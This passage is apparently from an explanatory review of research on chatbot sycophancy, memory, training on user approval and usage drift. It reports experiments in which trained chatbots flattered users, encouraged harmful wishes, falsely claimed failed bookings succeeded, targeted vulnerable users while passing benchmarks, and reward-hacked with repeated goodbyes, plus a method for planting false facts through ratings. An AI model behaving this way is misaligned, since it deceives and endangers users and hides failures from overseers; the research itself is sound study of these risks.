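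The study compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. It also measured what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. Still, each person used a chatbot chosen at random, so the difference in replies must have caused the difference in judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that models affirm people's actions about 50% more often than other people do.

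Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A user who returns for more validation starts another round of the loop, and companies that train models on user ratings can spread the effect to other users. The experiments support the idea that a chatbot's agreement makes users more certain of their views within a conversation, but none has followed users through the dozens of rounds that the simulated spirals take.

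### A month with ChatGPT

The longest controlled study in this area is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked volunteers to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

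Participants were randomly assigned a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). For the same amount of use, the voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less dependent, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice did, but less dependent.

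These differences are tiny, and adjusting for time spent makes them harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. The form of the chatbot thus changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort a comparison between randomised groups.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* found that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day during a month-long trial ended it lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. The paper calls this a correlation because participants chose their own hours. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell a little across all participants, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes might have happened anyway because of holidays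 or the season. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In a companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users and ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as affection, dependence or pet names. They also followed heavy users of voice mode over three months. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users they analysed rarely or never showed any given sign, but for a few, the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

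Trends over time provide a rough test of the loop. If talking to ChatGPT usually drew people in further, emotional signs should have become more common among heavy users as the weeks went by. For most of them the signs stayed level or declined, and only a small group showed an increase. Any such loop therefore seems to affect a minority, which a platform-wide average could easily hide. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the increase.

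### How memory carries a belief forward

Without a memory feature, the loop stops when the user closes the conversation, because the chatbot starts the next one without any information from the last. With memory, the loop can continue across conversations. Software picks out facts and opinions from earlier conversations and, in many products, adds them as text before the user's next question. A stored belief can then shape the answer to a request that doesn't mention it, which *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls memory-induced sycophancy. Suppose a man tells a chatbot in March that he distrusts his doctor, and in June asks it what a medicine does. The chatbot can now support his distrust even though he hasn't mentioned it in the new conversation, resuming the loop.

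Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. They then asked several models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1, which suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

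Agreeing with a user is often right, and a profile may help a model agree when it should. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The researchers sent 14 models messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile matters more than the presence of extra text.

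*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher failure rates, with a median of 97.8% across 18 models and a low of 59% for GPT-5.2. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often real conversations go wrong. If the attempts are independent, a 97.8% failure rate over three attempts implies a rate of at least 72% on a single attempt, which is still high for questions that call for a neutral answer.

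Withholding most memories from a chatbot could reduce sycophancy, but it would also make the memory feature much less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting they tested, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but models failed to use a helpful memory 97% of the time, up from 20%.

### Do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

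A spiral develops over many messages, so it matters whether a chatbot that handles a single message well still does so after hundreds. One reason it might not is that language models learn to continue a text plausibly. After a long exchange in which the chatbot has agreed with a theory, more agreement is a more natural continuation than a sudden objection. Batista and Griffiths list this pressure towards consistency among the possible causes of sycophancy.

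The most detailed evidence from real conversations is also the most selective, because it covers only people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people and found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That category is broad. It includes summarising what the user said to signal understanding, which occurred in 36% of messages and can be ordinary good listening. It also includes ascribing grand significance to the user or the conversation, which occurred in 37.5% and is harder to excuse.

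In these logs, users and chatbots escalated together. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards on these subjects may weaken over many turns. But people already attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and talk for longer, and the study has no comparison group of users who came to no harm.

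Controlled tests, which can hold the user constant, suggest that conversation length alone is not the main problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated science and coding questions before a message, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. An equally long conversation that revealed a user's personality and opinions raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different user. Pulipaka and colleagues found that placing their questions at the end of a longer conversation hardly changed the failure rate. However, Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so length may also affect some models.

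In all these tests, the researchers fixed the earlier conversation or had software play the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, a public test in which the two sides react to each other. One language model plays a user with ideas about, say, a conspiracy or a conscious AI, and another replies for 20 turns. A third model scores each reply for pushback, escalation, encouragement of delusions and six other behaviours. This is closer to a real feedback loop, although 20 turns is far fewer than the tens of thousands of messages that some of Moore's participants exchanged.

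### Is heavy use a cause or a symptom?

People who are lonely or becoming unwell may seek out long conversations. If so, hours of use would be linked to harm even if chatbots did nothing to worsen it. The trial by Fang and colleagues lends this some support, since people's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness at the end. The researchers adjusted for that starting point, but this cannot account for changes during the month. For example, somebody whose marriage breaks up in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

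The randomised part of the trial supports the same conclusion. People assigned the engaging voice spent about 40% more time with ChatGPT than those assigned text, but they were not worse off at the end of the month. If extra time were harmful in itself, some harm should have appeared. However, the difference was under two minutes a day, which may be too little to cause harm, and the voice may have had benefits that hid any harm.

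Self-selection cannot explain the results of the sycophancy experiments, because the researchers decided who got which chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also found similar effects across different kinds of people, so users don't have to be vulnerable to be affected. But feeling more certain about a quarrel is very different from having a delusion. There is therefore good evidence that one conversation can cause small shifts in judgement, but only weak evidence that chatbots cause dependence, isolation or psychosis.

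Both explanations can be true of the same person. Her state of mind can lead her to the chatbot, and its replies can then make that state worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open their invented users seemed to disagreement. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. So someone who arrives with a fixed idea is likely to meet less resistance than someone with doubts, and may leave more convinced of it.

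The right remedy depends on whether heavy use is only a symptom of distress or the chatbot's replies also cause harm. If heavy use is only a symptom, limiting conversation length would leave people as unwell as before, and incidents would rise mainly because more people in distress had begun to use the product. If the replies cause some of the harm, a less agreeable chatbot would reduce harm among the same users. An A/B test of such a chatbot, or of one without memory, could show which explanation is correct if it followed heavy users for several months. Phang and colleagues think that people should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, which is reasonable, but the users most affected may be the least likely to volunteer.

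## What happens when user approval becomes a training signal?

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a critical one. When a company trains its model on such ratings, one user's preference for agreement makes the model more likely to agree with other users, whose reactions then shape the next version.

### How ratings change a model

Most users never rate a reply. A company that wants to train on ratings therefore builds a reward model, a separate model that learns from the rated replies to predict how users would react to any other reply. The company then uses the reward model's predictions as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. It can also train on reactions other than ratings, such as whether the user continued the conversation or came back the next day.

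As with the business plan described earlier, the effect of user approval depends on its weight. Suppose a woman asks whether her first novel is ready for publishers, and it isn't. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.6 with users. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users and the main reward gets the rest, the totals are:

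**honest reply: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.6 × w = 1 − 0.4w**

**flattering reply: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w**

The honest and flattering replies have equal totals when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that weight, the flattering reply scores higher.

The harder the company trains the chatbot, the more abruptly its behaviour changes at that point. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier version, and a weaker penalty makes a small lead in score matter more. In the standard formula, a lead of *d* multiplies the odds of a reply by e^(kd), where *k* grows as the penalty shrinks. The table applies this formula to a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often.

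| Weight on users | Honest total | Flattering total | Flattering replies after gentle training (k = 10) | Flattering replies after hard training (k = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 38% | under 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.780 | 0.765 | 46% | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 55% | 98% |
| 0.65 | 0.740 | 0.795 | 63% | over 99% |

When training is hard, raising the weight from 0.55 to 0.60 increases the share of novelists the chatbot flatters from one in twenty to nearly all. The same increase has a barely noticeable effect when training is gentle.

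The flip can also happen while the weight stays the same. At a weight of 0.5, the honest reply leads by 0.80 to 0.75. Suppose people who dislike flattery then leave or stop rating, and the remaining users rate the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 1.0. The totals become 0.75 and 0.80, so the next round of training favours flattery. The weight above which flattery wins has fallen from 4/7 to 4/9 because the raters have changed.

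According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more agreeable, roughly speaking, if replies that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Training can amplify a link between agreement and reward among the replies the model already gives, so the model doesn't have to discover a new kind of flattery. Human preference data do seem to contain such a link. Earlier research summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes forbidding any increase in agreement during training and otherwise staying as close as possible to the model that ordinary training would have produced.

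### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the experiment that started research on this feedback loop. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each of four settings, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ratings for the new version, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

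| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | Encouraged the wish and left out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Said that it had succeeded, ignored the failure, or questioned whether the trip was wise |
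| Advice on trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Left out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

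In these runs every user rewarded bad replies, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only a few simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

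Training produces such targeting because it earns more reward than giving everyone the same kind of reply. Suppose a reply earns 1 point if it pleases the user and 0 if it doesn't. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, and harmful encouragement for everyone earns 0.02. Giving good advice to the 98% who prefer it and encouragement to the other 2% earns 1.00. The gain is tiny, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it. Feedback from paid raters carries less risk of this kind, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

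Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Those tests use general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

### Why the fixes fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. But the models' scores on the public tests improved, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the fix had worked.

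They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less able to recognise. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the overt harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through.

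A company may not catch the problem by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

These results depend on simulated users and on training that mainly rewarded their approval. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real people who reward harmful replies would be enough to produce the harm. The 2% experiment supports that argument. But each simulated user came with a written description and rated replies consistently, whereas real vulnerable people are harder to recognise and less predictable. Companies also combine approval with rewards for accuracy and safety. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training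 can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in products.

Other research has tested parts of the argument on real people. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues cite this study as partial confirmation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or their decisions, some of which had real stakes. This is a much more direct test than a sycophancy benchmark, but a sample of ordinary participants could still miss behaviour that a model shows to only one person in fifty.

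### Live tests on a companion app

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its users' behaviour to make these chatbots more engaging. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one that users were most likely to respond well to. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention (the share of new users who are active on a given day after their first conversation) by more than 30%.

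The company compared three reward models over 30 days, each against a chatbot without one:

| The reward model favoured replies after which the user would | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The system that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17% in the same test, and the system that lengthened them most had the smallest effect on retention. Rejecting replies that people would have asked to replace seems to have kept more users than prolonging conversations did, perhaps simply because the chatbot gave fewer bad answers. Higher retention alone is therefore poor evidence of manipulation. But Irvine and colleagues judged success by engagement, not by whether users became lonelier or more dependent, so the tests cannot rule out harm.

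In these tests, Chai used the reward model to choose among the chatbot's replies but did not change the chatbot itself. Irvine and colleagues planned a "data fly-wheel", in which new conversations would be used to retrain the chatbot and the reward model alternately, but left it for future work.

A company can also optimise for engagement by choosing which models to offer. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Chai compared systems by retention and time spent over 30 days. A random mixture of three small models beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both. If a company keeps whichever system wins such comparisons, users' habits shape the product even if the company never trains a model on them.

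### Live tests at Meta

Meta went further and trained the model itself. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, but they do so for only about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week.

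The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million replies. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

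| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million replies. To get them, Meta accepted a one-sixth drop in the model's helpfulness score. The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user may be least able to check whether a pleasing answer is a good one.

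The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not asked to leave. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's reward for continued conversation therefore pushed chatbots towards longer conversations, while Meta's reward for hearts pushed them towards ending conversations.

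Less visibly, the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, because people rarely like being told no. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. Rewarding hearts alone would therefore have done little to make the chatbot accurate or cautious.

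The random assignment makes this strong evidence that training on approval changes a live product. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers counted hearts but did not measure what happened to users afterwards. They also describe only one round of training, and a feedback loop needs at least two. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is better known and also changed a live product, but it was not a controlled experiment.

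### What users approve of on Claude.ai

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions go against her values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation could have such an effect. It distinguishes three forms:

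- **Reality distortion** is the risk that the user comes to believe something false. A severe case is a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion** is the risk that the chatbot's moral verdicts replace the user's own, as when someone asks it over and over whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion** is the risk that the user hands over decisions that depend on her values, for example by sending a partner messages that the chatbot wrote.

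Claude models rated severity in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, using Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to researchers. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). The other two forms were each severe in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in a mental health crisis. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

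The risk varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The chatbot mostly distorted reality by endorsing what users already believed, and it rarely invented things. In most of these cases the distortion grew as the conversation continued, which fits the spirals in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

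The researchers looked separately for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had taken a regretted or misaligned action in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

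All these figures depend on the classifier. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. If a person rated a conversation mild and the classifier rated it moderate, that would count as agreement, even though the study's comparisons often depend on the distinction between the two. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

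To find out whether people approve of such conversations, the researchers looked at those that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms. It was also higher when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because people who have been misled don't know it. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret.

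One would expect this pattern if approval rewards harmful replies, but it has other possible explanations. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Timing may also account for part of the gap. Approval of all conversations rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and flagged conversations were more common in the later months. Flagged conversations would therefore have a higher approval rate than the average for the whole period even if users liked them no more than other conversations from the same month.

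### Does a company's own reward model correct for this?

Companies rarely train directly on raw thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selections should have grown with the size of the set, but it hardly changed in either direction.

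The preference model did not reproduce users' apparent liking for such replies, but it did not correct for it either. This is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings alone, because training against this model would probably not make the problem much worse, at least on these prompts.

One example from the test shows how hard it is to label such replies. A user who is behind on a report and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to decide what he should do next. Two replies tell him to eat and then go back to work, but one also hands the decision back to him. The preference model gave that reply −0.14 and the more directive one 0.84. The study counts the preferred reply as disempowering, but the user asked for a decision and may be well served by getting one. If many flagged conversations are like this, users' approval of them is less worrying. The researchers acknowledge that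 their results could reflect a real wish to defer.

### A rising rate without a known cause

Sharma and colleagues also tracked more than 500,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of vulnerability also increased. The share of conversations in which a user adopted a false belief reached about 1% in August, then partly declined.

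Unlike the figures from the incident databases, this is a rate, and the researchers measured it the same way throughout. But the denominator includes only conversations that users chose to rate. As models get better at coding, for example, fewer people may complain about broken code, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of rated conversations without becoming more common on the platform.

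Risky subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so a change of subject cannot account for the whole increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out, so the new models cannot be the full explanation either. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes are probably at work and decline to attribute the rise to any one of them.

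That restraint is justified, because the study does not show that training on user approval caused the increase, or even how much the thumbs ratings influenced the models. A more direct test would replay the same recent conversations with an older and a newer model, much as OpenAI does before a release. If the newer model produced more distortion, it would have contributed to the increase. If both produced the same amount, the explanation would lie with the users or with which conversations they rated.

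### Deliberate abuse of the feedback channel

People can also give false ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user with an ordinary account could in principle plant false information in a model through prompts and ratings alone, and that other users would then receive it as fact. The researchers used the technique to insert invented creatures, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

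A company might not notice such an attack, because the model's general abilities hardly change. To find the upper limit of the effect, the researchers put false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions about it, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and a training set of 2,000 examples, a tenth of them malicious. One person would struggle to supply a tenth of the ratings on a platform with millions of users. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, in which case a platform's size protects it less than it seems to. Training can also give rare ratings extra weight. Meta raised hearts from 0.1% of replies to 10% of its training data, which gave each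 heart far more influence. The experiments therefore show that the method has a weakness, but they don't establish how exposed any particular product is.

### Why companies still want user feedback

Users find failures that no test anticipated, and they report them without being paid. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. A company that ignored its users' reactions would take longer to learn that its chatbot was giving bad legal advice or misunderstanding a dialect.

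Much user feedback is in the conversations themselves. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations for comments on earlier replies, such as corrections or rephrased requests. In the conversations labelled by hand, more than half of users' messages after the first contained such feedback. Most of it was negative. The complaints mostly pointed to poor answers rather than safety rules, since chatbots refused fewer than 3% of requests and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

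Praise was less reliable. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare models, many of the praised replies followed attempts to get round a model's safety training, and users were praising the model for complying. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests that the model had handled well. Whether praise rewards good work or harmful compliance can therefore depend on the site.

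Training on this feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Mistral and Vicuna, to imitate praised replies and avoid criticised ones. With data from WildChat, Mistral improved on both an easy and a hard test, while Vicuna barely changed on the easy test and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on the hard one. With data from LMSYS, Vicuna's score on the hard test fell to 21.3. Part of the trouble is that feedback is hard to recognise. The language model that labelled the training data found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked by hand, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

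Ratings on the Chai app also suggest that low ratings are a more useful signal than high ones. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating did little to distinguish one reply from another. Using a reward model to select for four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length, but using one to avoid one- and two-star replies made conversations about 10% longer.

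But training on complaints can also discourage honesty. In a study by Williams and colleagues, simulated customers gave a thumbs-down when the chatbot truthfully told them that a booking had failed, and training on those ratings taught it to hide the failure. A low rating is a good reason to examine a reply, but somebody still has to find out whether the user was unhappy with the quality of the reply or with the news it contained.

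## What is drift, and how can a model cause it?

A model can become more harmful even if nobody retrains it, because its users, their questions and the right answers keep changing after the company finishes testing it. Sometimes the model itself causes these changes, and then retraining it on fresh data, the usual remedy, can make the problem worse.

### Four kinds of drift

A precise definition of drift starts with a model's input, *x*, and the right output, *y*. For a chatbot that gives advice on symptoms, *x* is a user's message and *y* is whether that user needs a doctor. Three probabilities describe the conditions in which the chatbot works. P(x) is how often each kind of message arrives, P(y) is the share of users who need a doctor, and P(y|x) is the chance that a user who sends a given message needs one. Any of these probabilities can change, and the chatbot can change too.

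| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | More elderly people start asking, while the right advice for any given message stays the same |
| The outcomes, P(y) | During a flu epidemic, more of the people who ask need a doctor |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | A new virus spreads, and a dry cough that used to call for rest now calls for a test |
| The model's behaviour | The company replaces the model under the same name, and the same message gets a different answer |

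These changes often happen together. During a flu epidemic, more people write about fever, and a fever is also more likely to mean flu, so all three probabilities change at once.

A change in P(y) can make a model look worse than it is. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which claims insurers will refuse. Insurers refused 44.8% of claims in the first month of the test and 33.0% over the whole year. Between those periods, an accuracy score that depends on how common refusals are fell from 0.881 to 0.777, while one that doesn't fell by only 0.035. Suppose a model flags 80% of the claims that insurers refuse and 20% of the claims they pay. When insurers refuse 44.8% of claims, 76% of the claims it flags are refused. When they refuse 33.0%, that falls to 66%, even though the model is just as good at telling the two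 kinds of claim apart.

Drift in the model's own behaviour is the easiest kind for outsiders to miss. OpenAI released all five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name, and it did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle. So a school that tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 would have tested a different model from the one its pupils used a year later.

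### How a shift in use raises the rate of harm

A platform's overall rate of harm is a weighted average:

**overall rate = sum of (share of use × rate of harm) over all categories of use**

The rate can therefore rise while the model stays the same, if people shift towards a riskier category of use. The table starts with rates of 8% for conversations about relationships and 1% for everything else. The 8% is close to the share of relationship conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for disempowerment risk on Claude.ai. The shares of use and the improved rates in the last row are invented.

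| | Share about relationships | Rate in those | Rate in the rest | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 8% | 1% | 1.35% |
| Only use changes | 10% | 8% | 1% | 1.70% |
| Use changes more, and the model improves | 12% | 7% | 0.9% | 1.63% |

In the second row, the overall rate rises by 26% without any change to the model. In the last row, the model has become safer in both categories, but the overall rate is still 21% higher than at the start.

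A company can separate the two effects by applying the new rates to the old mix of use. For the last row this gives 1.21%, which is 11% below the starting point and shows that the model improved. The higher figure is also correct, because more conversations in every thousand now carry the risk. So the strong form of the claim, that harm becomes more frequent per use, can be true even if a platform's engineers have made every answer safer.

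### What people now bring to chatbots

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said this use had not been a primary focus a year earlier and promised to give it more weight in safety work. OpenAI published no figures at the time, but later studies of use support this observation.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed the same people over time and found that they began with a narrow set of uses and gradually took on a wider range of topics, including sensitive ones such as health and mental health. A growing platform also attracts new kinds of users, but that cannot explain a change within one person. The range of topics widened markedly after the release of GPT-4o, so the new model may have led people to ask about more of their lives. They may also have become used to chatbots by then.

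Public chat logs from Australia show a similar change. Writing tasks made up 54% of conversations in November 2023 and more than half in early 2024, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). By 2025, users increasingly turned to conversational, reflective and personal topics. Monthly shares in such logs can jump when a few heavy users arrive or leave, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

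The share of conversations devoted to each use can also change for reasons that have little to do with users' habits. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic (2026), in its March report on economic uses of Claude, attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that more casual users signed up around February. Programmers were also moving their work from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products, which raises the share of the other uses on Claude.ai. If the rate of harm on Claude.ai had risen in those months, Anthropic would have needed to rule out these explanations before blaming a new model.

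Some drift follows the calendar. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems, investments and emotional troubles. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If advice on health or tax goes wrong more often than help with business letters, the rate of harm will rise every weekend and every April even if the software stays the same.

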